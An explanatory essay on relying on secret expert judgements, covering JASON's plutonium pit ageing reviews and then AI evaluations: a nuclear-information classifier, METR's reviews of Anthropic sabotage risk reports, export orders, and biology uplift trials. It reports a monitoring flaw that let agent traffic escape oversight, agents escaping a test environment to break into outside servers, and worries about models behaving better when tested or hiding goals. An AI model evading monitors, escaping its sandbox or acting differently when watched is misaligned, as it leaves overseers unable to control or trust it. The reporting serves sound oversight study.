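In 2018 the NNSA planned to make at least 80 pits a year by 2030, and opponents of the plan cited JASON's 2006 review. Terry Wallace, then director of Los Alamos, answered that "We disagree significantly" with JASON's findings, according to *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* (Physics Today, 2018). He argued that ageing also includes plutonium's reactions with other parts of the pit and the weapon. He thought that if an enemy flooded an incoming warhead with neutrons, an old pit might fail where a new one would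 survive. He compared American warheads to Ferraris because their designers had left little margin.

These questions were partly different from the one JASON had answered. JASON had reviewed how changes in the plutonium itself would affect the first stage's performance, and its summary said the high explosive and other components also needed attention. Someone could agree with JASON about the metal and still worry about corrosion on its surface. But Wallace's laboratory stood to gain a great deal of work from new pit production, and he gave no public figures for how much shorter the lifetimes should be.

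Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium expert who directed Los Alamos until 1997, made a more serious complaint. He told Physics Today that the two laboratories' scientists had disagreed about ageing but had come under pressure to reach a consensus that JASON could review. He said that they had left important issues unresolved, and that research on pit ageing fell sharply after JASON's report. He added that Los Alamos researchers had since reinterpreted results from underground experiments in a way that suggested the lifetime estimates needed revising.

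Part of this account fits the public record. JASON reviewed a joint assessment by both laboratories, and in 2019 it agreed that research on ageing had been neglected. The magazine did not identify who had applied the pressure, and Hecker's is the only public account of it. If he is right, the outside review lost some of its value, because a reviewer who receives one agreed answer may never see why the laboratories disagreed. JASON's members could have asked in their meetings about disagreements, but the public summary does not record whether they did.

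The NNSA's position was more cautious than Wallace's. A spokesperson said that JASON had "validated the framework" for judging lifetimes, but that its estimates covered most but not all weapon types. In 2014, Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel had told Congress that ageing was one reason for making new pits, but the basis for his concern was secret.

Even people who accepted a lifetime of 100 years disagreed about how many pits to make. Donald Cook, a former head of the NNSA's weapons programmes, calculated that replacing every pit in the stockpile within a century would take about 40 new pits a year, or close to 60 because production was starting late. Keeping the oldest pits below about 85 years would take roughly 80 a year. Greg Mello of the Los Alamos Study Group replied that a factory with two shifts could make 160 a year, so the country could wait until 2050 and still replace every pit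 in 25 years. Cook doubted that a second shift would double the output, because some heat treatments occupy the equipment for up to 72 hours. JASON could not settle this argument by studying the physics, because the disagreement was about factories, the future size of the arsenal and how much risk to accept.

### The 2019 letter

In 2018 a Senate committee told the NNSA to have JASON assess the research on plutonium ageing again. The subject was too large to study in one summer, so the NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff agreed to begin with a short letter and decide later whether a full study was necessary. JASON wrote the letter in November 2019, while working under the NNSA's rescue contract.

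Experiments over the previous decade had found changes in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium. JASON saw no "impending issues for the stockpile", but it warned that the computer codes might not be valid for very old pits. It said the laboratories had not given pit aging enough priority and recommended exploring subcritical experiments with old and new pits. It also listed ways to gain margin without new pits, such as changing the boost gas. It warned that altering the high explosive might take warheads too far from the designs the laboratories had tested.

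JASON then urged the government to restore pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible", because new facilities and skills would take so long to build that, even in the best case, some pits would be 80 years old before the country could replace them. It recommended this as insurance and had not found that an 80-year-old pit would fail. It put its detailed findings in a secret appendix.

The NNSA sent the letter to Congress in April 2020 and stated its full agreement in a covering letter (NNSA, 2020). It enclosed separate responses from Los Alamos and Livermore, and said that neither necessarily reflected its own opinion. Letting the laboratories reply under their own names was at least better than a single agreed assessment.

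Outsiders had much less information than in 2006. Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that JASON provided "no data at all on anything" to support its call for rapid production, according to FAS's *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020). Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland thought the most interesting sentence was JASON's request for research into when ageing would become unacceptable. He took this to mean that nobody yet knew, despite the confident minimum lifetimes given in 2006.

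No public evidence suggests that JASON recommended production because the NNSA was paying to keep the group going, and the same letter criticized the neglect of a programme that the NNSA oversaw. But an outsider who could not read the appendix could not rule out that motive, which is one reason a reviewer should not depend on a single client.

In 2021 the NNSA responded to the criticism by beginning a ten-year research plan on plutonium and pit ageing, which GAO reported would cost about $1 billion. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, wanted to make new pits immediately rather than wait for the results. In remarks quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026), he said that the laboratory could prove neither that the old pits would fail nor that they would work.

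### The summary of March 2026

Congress ordered the full study in the energy and water spending act for fiscal year 2024. JASON's two-page unclassified summary, *Plutonium Aging*, is dated 25 March 2026.

JASON wrote that before 2010, tests of plutonium as old as the stockpile's had shown no evidence of degradation in the properties that matter to weapons. After 2010, scientists began to see some ageing effects in stockpile-age and artificially aged samples. Five years into the NNSA's research plan, the results showed gradual changes "at a level that do not call into question present weapons performance". JASON formally found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly".

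The summary contains no estimate of how long a pit will last. JASON neither repeated nor withdrew its earlier figure of 100 years. It expected the laboratories to have updated assessments for each weapon type by fiscal year 2030 if the NNSA funded and organised the work properly.

Much of the remaining work depends on a delayed project in Nevada, the Enhanced Capability for Subcritical Experiments. Its main machine, Scorpius, will take X-ray images of plutonium as explosives compress it. These experiments should help answer the question JASON raised in 2006 by showing how aged plutonium behaves in conditions much closer to a real implosion. JASON wanted the first experiment before fiscal year 2030 if possible and no later than 2035.

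JASON called certain statistical analyses "multivariate, difficult, and risky", especially those using old data collected for other purposes. It said that such work needed thorough documentation and "rigorous external peer review" before officials used it for important national security decisions. Old nuclear tests are an obvious source of such data, so the warning may apply to the kind of reinterpretation that Hecker had mentioned, but the public text does not name the analyses, so this cannot be confirmed.

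JASON also recommended building the capability to produce pits. It said that the NNSA must prioritize the subcritical experiments "along with establishing pit production capabilities that may be needed" to deal with any future ageing problem. This wording was milder than the "as expeditiously as possible" of 2019.

### The fight over two pages

The timing of the summary's release mattered because the NNSA was taking public comments on pit production until 16 July 2026. In its draft environmental statement, the NNSA argued that it needed more production partly "to mitigate risks associated with plutonium aging". It rejected relying only on the more than 15,000 stored pits, partly because they age too.

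On 6 July, lawyers for groups that had sued over the programme demanded JASON's summary and two other documents (Coghlan 2026, *Plaintiffs Demand Release of Critical Documents and Extension of Public Comment Period*). Nine days later, on the eve of the deadline, the Union of Concerned Scientists published the copy it had received under the Freedom of Information Act. The title page was marked "Unclassified", but the NNSA had blacked out every sentence of JASON's text, citing an exemption for internal government deliberations.

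Dylan Spaulding, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked whether the NNSA was suppressing findings that ran counter to its programme. He said in the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) that if the study supported the NNSA, the agency would have had an interest in publishing it. On 7 August, about three weeks after blacking out the summary, the NNSA released all of it, which makes it hard to believe that the text had ever been dangerous. The summary included a recommendation in the NNSA's favour, so by hiding everything the agency had made a fairly balanced document look damning.

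Both critics and the NNSA could now quote JASON. The critics emphasized the slow ageing of the pits. Tom Clements, the director of a South Carolina watchdog group, wrote in SRS Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026) that JASON's findings did not support a rapid return to production, and proposed putting the South Carolina factory on hold. Jay Coghlan of Nuclear Watch New Mexico said that the ageing "excuse doesn't really hold water". According to Fretwell's article in the South Carolina newspaper The State, *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (2026), the NNSA interpreted the report differently.

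The critics were right about the main finding but sometimes overstated it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico wrote that little, if anything, had changed since 2006, but JASON reported ageing effects that scientists had not seen then. Clements wrote that JASON did not call new pit production a priority, but JASON's sentence about what the NNSA "must prioritize" covers production capabilities as well as experiments. The Union of Concerned Scientists left the recommendation on production out of its statement on the release. Two months later, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) reported the recommendation in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* and argued more carefully that JASON had repeated its advice without the urgency of 2019.

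The NNSA's argument also had a gap, because a recommendation to establish some capability does not justify any particular number of pits. The draft environmental statement covered production of up to 205 a year, but nothing in JASON's summary supports that figure or even the 80 a year that the law requires. The NNSA has other grounds for making pits. It told the public in 2019 that federal law and national policy required at least 80 a year and that it had no discretion to consider alternatives. That argument may be legally sound, but it does not depend on how fast plutonium ages.

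The argument for starting early is also stronger than the critics allowed, because JASON's finding was about present performance and replacing the pits would take decades. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that the NNSA, in its 2027 budget request, did not expect to finish the South Carolina factory until between late 2031 and mid-2035. At 80 pits a year, replacing 4,000 would take another 50 years. Someone worried about the pits of the 2060s can therefore accept everything JASON wrote and still want to begin now, though someone who trusts the 100-year minimum can just as reasonably wait for the experiments.

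Once the text was public, anyone could check much of this. They could compare JASON's wording in 2006, 2019 and 2026 and see that both sides had quoted it selectively. They could also read the unclassified research on plutonium and see that the oldest pits, made around 1978, had reached about half the minimum lifetime JASON had given for most types.

The NNSA withheld the full report, so outside readers could not find out how large the changes seen since 2010 were, how much margin any warhead had left, or which types had fallen short of 100 years in 2006. It also did not publish an internal Energy Department review of the production plans, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico sued for that review in July. The 2026 summary lists no authors. The public summary of the 2006 review listed all 13, which let readers look up their expertise and their connections to the laboratories.

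## AI capability claims made on withheld evidence

### Nuclear weapons knowledge

The NNSA, which blacked out JASON's summary in July 2026, also tests AI models for what they can reveal about nuclear weapons. It works on these tests with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The public learned of the tests from Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (November 2024), a few weeks after President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

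Anthropic could hardly have done this testing alone. A tester has to know which of the model's answers are correct and which of the correct ones would help someone build a weapon. An engineer without a Q clearance is not allowed to see the data needed to judge that, but the NNSA's experts are, so Anthropic depends on the agency to find out how dangerous its product is.

The test questions and the models' answers stayed secret, but in August 2025 the partners announced a classifier, a safeguard program that sorts conversations about nuclear matters into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary testing. The company had already begun using the classifier on real conversations with Claude, and said early data suggested it worked well on them.

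FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs as the basis for the classifier. To protect users' privacy, the partners tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had judged those prompts correctly.

At 96 per cent, the classifier would have got about 12 of 300 prompts wrong. With so few prompts, chance alone could move the score by about two percentage points either way. An overall score also combines two kinds of mistake. If half of the 300 prompts were dangerous, a classifier that missed 12 of them and flagged no harmless ones would score 96 per cent, but it would let through 8 per cent of dangerous conversations. A classifier that caught every dangerous prompt but flagged 12 harmless ones would get the same score, and it would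 wrongly flag 8 per cent of harmless conversations, many of them presumably from students and engineers. Artificial prompts may also be easier to judge than questions from someone who is hiding their purpose.

The NNSA helped to design the classifier and then graded its answers, so it was not an independent reviewer. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic and the NNSA had also spent over a year looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings. Anthropic had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the agency, which had a practical reason to want a model it could use.

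The accuracy figure measures how well the filter works, not how much Claude could help a bomb-maker who got past it. The NNSA presumably has a view on that, at least for the models it has tested. Outsiders can't infer from the filter's existence that the tests found something alarming, because a careful company might build one as a precaution even if they hadn't.

### Redacted passages in risk reports

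Anthropic let an outside reviewer, the AI evaluation non-profit METR, say much more about the company's reports on sabotage risk. By this Anthropic means the risk that a model acting on its own will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The reports are partly about capability, because a model that cannot complete long tasks or hide its reasoning is unlikely to get far with sabotage. METR read the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public versions.

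The first report covered the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed that the risk was low and assessed the redactions on four points:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much;
- whether its published reasons for removing it were right;
- whether it had struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's;
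- whether any missing passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could be confident that the rest of the text was intact. METR accepted Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions, which were preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information.

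Some of the withheld material affected METR's assessment. To judge whether Opus 4 was dramatically more capable than an earlier model, METR used Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for training, a measure that accounts for better methods as well as more machines. It also relied on undisclosed details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarize this material, and the final report stated that METR had received it, but the estimate itself stayed hidden. METR said that no other redactions affected its assessment, and that its agreement about Opus 4.1 rested on redacted information. Outsiders therefore know which conclusion they must take on trust, which they could not learn from the NNSA's announcement.

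The review also changed the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR's questions included whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, but could not publish the answers.

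In early 2026 METR reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, of a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Five passages were missing from the public text, and Anthropic attributed four of the omissions to "intellectual property protection". In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that one of those four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The reviewers thought the fifth, removed for "public safety reasons", should also have been labelled as a matter of operational security. They judged that publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

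These are small corrections, and they make METR's general approval more believable. A larger gap lay in the private correspondence. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and METR did not review whether each answer should have gone into the public report. Some of the answers changed its judgement:

- METR dropped an objection about why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research, after Anthropic explained the cause privately.
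- It downgraded a concern about whether training had rewarded the model for seeking power. It did tell readers that Anthropic's automated scan had failed on 4 per cent of the training tasks, and that people had then made a basic check of those.
- Anthropic admitted that an experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model had probably scored lower than reported. This slightly reduced METR's worry about the model but slightly increased its worry that other experiments had unnoticed faults.

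METR marked where withheld information had influenced it. Readers can see that an objection disappeared, but in the first case they cannot tell whether the explanation would have satisfied them. METR used the five hidden passages and the private answers again in its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but they published serious doubts. They thought the model might recognize when it was being tested and behave better as a result. They also disliked that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on what the model could do unaided was a small survey of its own employees. They recorded their view as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. They said they would have been less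 confident overall if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, written after the first review, describes METR's interview with an Anthropic employee as a good way to answer people who worry that AI companies lie about their safety tests. An interview helps because a company that lies to a reviewer has to keep its story consistent under questioning. METR also has its own measurements of how long a task each model can complete. But most of the withheld evidence consisted of documents and answers that Anthropic supplied. GAO's auditors searched Livermore's files themselves when they investigated the X-ray laser, so they had a better chance than METR of finding an awkward result that nobody had mentioned.

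### The order to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic took its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular firm that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before it let any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use the models anywhere in the world. The Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman wrote that the company shut the models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes the US government's intervention as its most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

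The government did not publish the order, so *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) had to rely on Anthropic's description, which said the order cited "national security authorities". Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might misuse advanced models. That concern applies to powerful AI in general and does not identify what Fable 5 or Mythos 5 could do, how anyone had tested them, or how much more dangerous they were than models already on sale. The order implied that the models had dangerous capabilities, but the government never stated that claim in a form outsiders could examine.

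Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export law because it covered the use of a model, not only the transfer of technology.

Officials outside the Commerce Department seem to have had no formal chance to object. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Speed may have been a good reason to skip the review, since one lasting months is of little use if a dangerous model is already on sale. Laboratory officials would also report an urgent fault in a warhead immediately, but they could still draw on the directors' separate letters and the red teams' findings. No public evidence shows that anyone with access to the grounds for the June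 order was assigned to argue against it.

In late June the government let Anthropic release the models to certain trusted partners. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls completely. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic may have fixed a real danger, the danger may have been smaller than officials thought, or officials may still have believed in it but found the controls too burdensome. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, although the answer matters a great deal for how seriously they should take the next such order.

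DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This makes a quarrel with Anthropic a less likely explanation, but it isn't evidence of what either company's models could do.

An executive order issued the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement, but in October 2026 an analysis on the legal website Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. The government has good reasons to hide a test that would show an enemy what a model is useful for. It is harder to see the harm in saying who does the testing, what broad kinds of danger they look for,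 and whether a company can appeal. Without those facts, the public cannot judge the evidence or the procedure.

### Weaknesses in encryption

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects and breaks codes for the US government, told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. The agency said it was acting because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA joined two other agencies the same day in saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

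Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, that the government's new post-quantum standards were unaffected, and that the public was in no immediate danger. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected systems and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

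By then Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had confirmed part of the story. The centre advises the public and is part of the country's signals intelligence agency. Whitehouse told journalists, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

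Other people filled in what the officials had left out, some from secret briefings and some by guesswork. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of their comments. RSA and elliptic curves, which the table mentions, are the two main kinds of public-key cryptography on today's web.

| Speaker | Source of knowledge | Public comment |
|---|---|---|
| Ollie Whitehouse, National Cyber Security Centre | The US government, through classified channels | New and valid; affects algorithms in use; would not say which |
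| Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare | A briefing | "It's a big deal"; assume that RSA and elliptic curves are affected |
| Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA | Not stated | People are reading too much into the official advice |
| Bruce Schneier, security expert | Someone he considered reliable | One widely used elliptic curve is "broken", in the cryptographers' sense |
| Filippo Valsorda, cryptography engineer | Inference from the NSA's published guidance | 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed; RSA might do for now |

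Cryptographers may call a system broken once any attack takes less work than expected, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. Schneier's report and the official assurances could therefore both be true. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred his answer by comparing the methods the agency wanted removed with its standing advice. If he was right, the guidance had already revealed much of what the companies later declined to say, but engineers who followed his reasoning may have hurried to replace the wrong things first if he was mistaken.

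Whitehouse's confirmation is the nearest thing to a second opinion. Britain's signals intelligence agency has its own codebreakers who could judge such a discovery. But he said that his centre had learned of it from its American partner, and he referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. His reported remarks don't establish whether British mathematicians worked through the attack themselves, which would make "valid" an independent finding, or only read the NSA's account, which would mean he was passing on the NSA's opinion.

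It would also be reassuring if two companies had found the same flaw without consulting each other, since each would have replicated the other's work. But the companies wrote in their joint statement that they had "separately found weaknesses", which could mean they found the same weakness or different ones.

Their actions are better evidence than their words. Both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, after planning to take several years. They would probably not take on that expense for a discovery they thought trivial. However, security officials already wanted faster migration. Whitehouse used the news to tell British organisations that their deadlines "aren't optional", though his agency still gave them until the end of 2030 to convert their most important systems. The NSA wanted its operators to speed up immediately. The difference may be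 because the NSA protects information that must stay secret for decades, or because the two agencies disagree about how serious the weakness is.

Soghoian objected to how few people could speak. He understood that the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and risked losing access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke. Their silence therefore doesn't show that they agreed with the official account. He also asked whether the NSA had already known of the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. Only people with access to classified information can answer that, and the NSA itself had been the most useful public source on the technical side.

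Sparse information itself caused harm. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, while shares in security companies soared. By the end of the week, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a US official was reassuring people that they did not need to hoard food. The paper describes the statements of 5 December as a coordinated attempt by the companies and the administration to calm things down. Coordination made the message clearer, but it also meant that the public heard one agreed account from several speakers.

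Unlike the owner of a warhead, someone who has an attack on encryption may be able to prove that it works without explaining how. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a comment on earlier findings, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that a complete attack that runs in a few hours is extremely easy to verify. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. A company that wanted to hide the code could let outsiders set the challenge and check only the answer. This would still reveal which system was vulnerable, and it would not work for an attack that was faster than expected but still too slow to finish. Green noted that these subtler speed-ups are much harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but often only a human expert can tell whether it proves the theorem that matters.

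### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. Unreleased Claude models found the results, one of which was a new attack that would need a quantum computer. Anthropic released the mathematics in full, including computer-checked proofs.

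Anthropic had shown the results on 16 November to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an outside panel, which published its verdict on the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the importance of the attack as "asymptotic", meaning that it concerns how fast the work grows as the system gets larger. For a system of size n, with other features held fixed, the attack takes about n^O(log n) steps. The number of steps eventually grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ, but it can still be enormous at the sizes people use.

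Suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ n)². At n = 256, the base-2 logarithm is 8, so the new attack is far slower, taking 2¹²⁸⁰ steps against 2²⁵⁶ for the old one. At n = 4,096, the logarithm is 12, and the new attack is faster, taking 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps against 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. Both attacks take too many steps to ever be carried out at either size.

The new attack improves as the relevant size grows, but the real standards keep that size fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more components. The panel found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even their smallest versions. It called the scale "galactic" and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. It also expected others to improve the attack soon and urged the government to standardize alternatives based on different mathematics.

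Official bodies soon reached similar conclusions. NIST (2026), the American agency that sets the standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident that the standards were secure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026).

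Anthropic chose who saw the lattice results early, and the panel signed its assessment as a group without naming its members. Both would be serious weaknesses if the evidence were secret, as the missing names were in JASON's 2026 summary. They matter much less here because uninvited mathematicians could read the papers and repeat the panel's estimate, which would soon have embarrassed any reviewer who had been too lenient with Anthropic.

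The comparison makes openness look somewhat better than it is. Anthropic could safely publish the lattice attack because nobody can use it. If companies release harmless results and withhold dangerous ones, open review will mostly cover the results where a mistake would do the least damage. Publishing a working attack on encryption that banks still rely on would have been reckless, and few of the critics asked for that. Soghoian complained that the government would not even say which systems were affected.

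The panel made a more modest request, asking AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. Valsorda reasoned similarly two days later. He took the lattice papers as mildly good news because they suggested that the companies had attacked the new standards and found nothing better than this impractical result. He could not be sure, since the companies might have been holding something back. NIST's expression of confidence did not help with the other discoveries. It followed an assessment of the research that Anthropic had reported, and NIST did not mention the findings that the companies had disclosed privately.

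## Whether AI evaluation can meet the same conditions

Anyone with enough mathematics could check Anthropic's lattice papers, but most dangerous-capability claims rest on evidence that outsiders never see. One possible remedy is to copy the nuclear laboratories. The argument for doing so is that officials can reasonably rely on a secret judgement about a warhead under six conditions, and that AI evaluation could meet the same six:

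1. A rival of equal skill examines the work, with full access to the evidence.
2. The reviewers use methods of their own.
3. Experiments can show that a prediction was wrong.
4. The people under review do not choose the reviewers.
5. Dissent reaches the officials who decide.
6. The object changes slowly enough to study.

The laboratories have never fully met all six conditions. They have conducted no nuclear tests since 1992, and the director responsible for a warhead chooses the questions that the other laboratory's team answers. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies mostly fell well short of the standard the laboratories do meet, though it would be unfair to hold them to a higher one.

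### Access for a rival

In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI simultaneously published the results of tests on each other's public models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), the companies used simulated scenarios to look for sabotage, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong). No model seemed seriously misaligned, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than its o3 to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

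The two companies were peers in the National Academies' sense, since either could have built models like the ones it tested, but those models were already public. When Livermore assesses a Los Alamos warhead, its team works from the design and the records of old nuclear tests. The equivalent for an AI model would include its training data, the company's internal test results and unreleased versions. The exercise also could not show how much any model would help a novice, because it examined how models behave, and a model that readily gives instructions may give useless ones.

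Companies have commercial reasons not to give rivals much more access. A Livermore scientist who learns how a Los Alamos warhead works can't sell the design, but an AI company that learned a rival's training methods might use them to compete with it. Fuller access has therefore gone mostly to non-profit groups.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the early attempts. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one case, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitoring missed it. METR wrote that some of the flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that a reviewer inside a company can catch faults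 that outside testing would miss.

A second visit followed an accident that OpenAI revealed in July, in which its agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

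In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced in November gave them less, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research, one of the chosen groups, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

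### Two methods and two answers

Researchers have measured in quite different ways whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology. In one study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code on a computer. With AI models, their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper gives the gain as 4.16 times, but that figure seems to be a ratio of odds. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) then lists the result as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. An official who had only the headline figure could not notice the difference.

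*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports much less alarming results from a trial in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models as well as the internet completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

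These results don't contradict each other, because answering questions about a procedure is different from carrying it out. Unlike two calculations of the same property of a warhead, two AI evaluations can give different results without either being wrong, so reviewers first have to check whether both teams measured the same thing.

Separate teams may also share tools. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers extensively use their own models to grade other models, and that these graders can be fooled or systematically biased. If two evaluation teams used the same AI model to grade their tests, they would risk sharing its mistakes.

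### What the laboratory trial settled

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the AI evaluation most like a nuclear test, because its organizers chose the main measure in advance and the judges did not know which novices had used AI. The models' safety classifiers were off. The novices received no scientific instruction and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Because so few people in either group finished, the result was consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Even if AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would probably have missed it. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 recorded steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4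 times as likely, though it could not rule out a slight reduction.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. The table gives the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three central tasks.

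| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and were the least accurate, although the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. A panel of virologists asked to judge the danger in secret, without a trial, might have been confidently wrong. Similarly, the designers of the W52 warhead were sure enough of their calculations not to test it immediately.

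The trial's records later supported a different reading. In one task, the novices had to build a piece of DNA by choosing the right fragments from a supplied collection, and they could make that choice entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 eventually succeeded, so most seemed to have failed for lack of hands-on skill. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks with a colleague and found that many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Four more had used the wrong method. Only 29 people had reached the bench with a plan that could work, so the success rate at that stage may have been 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56).

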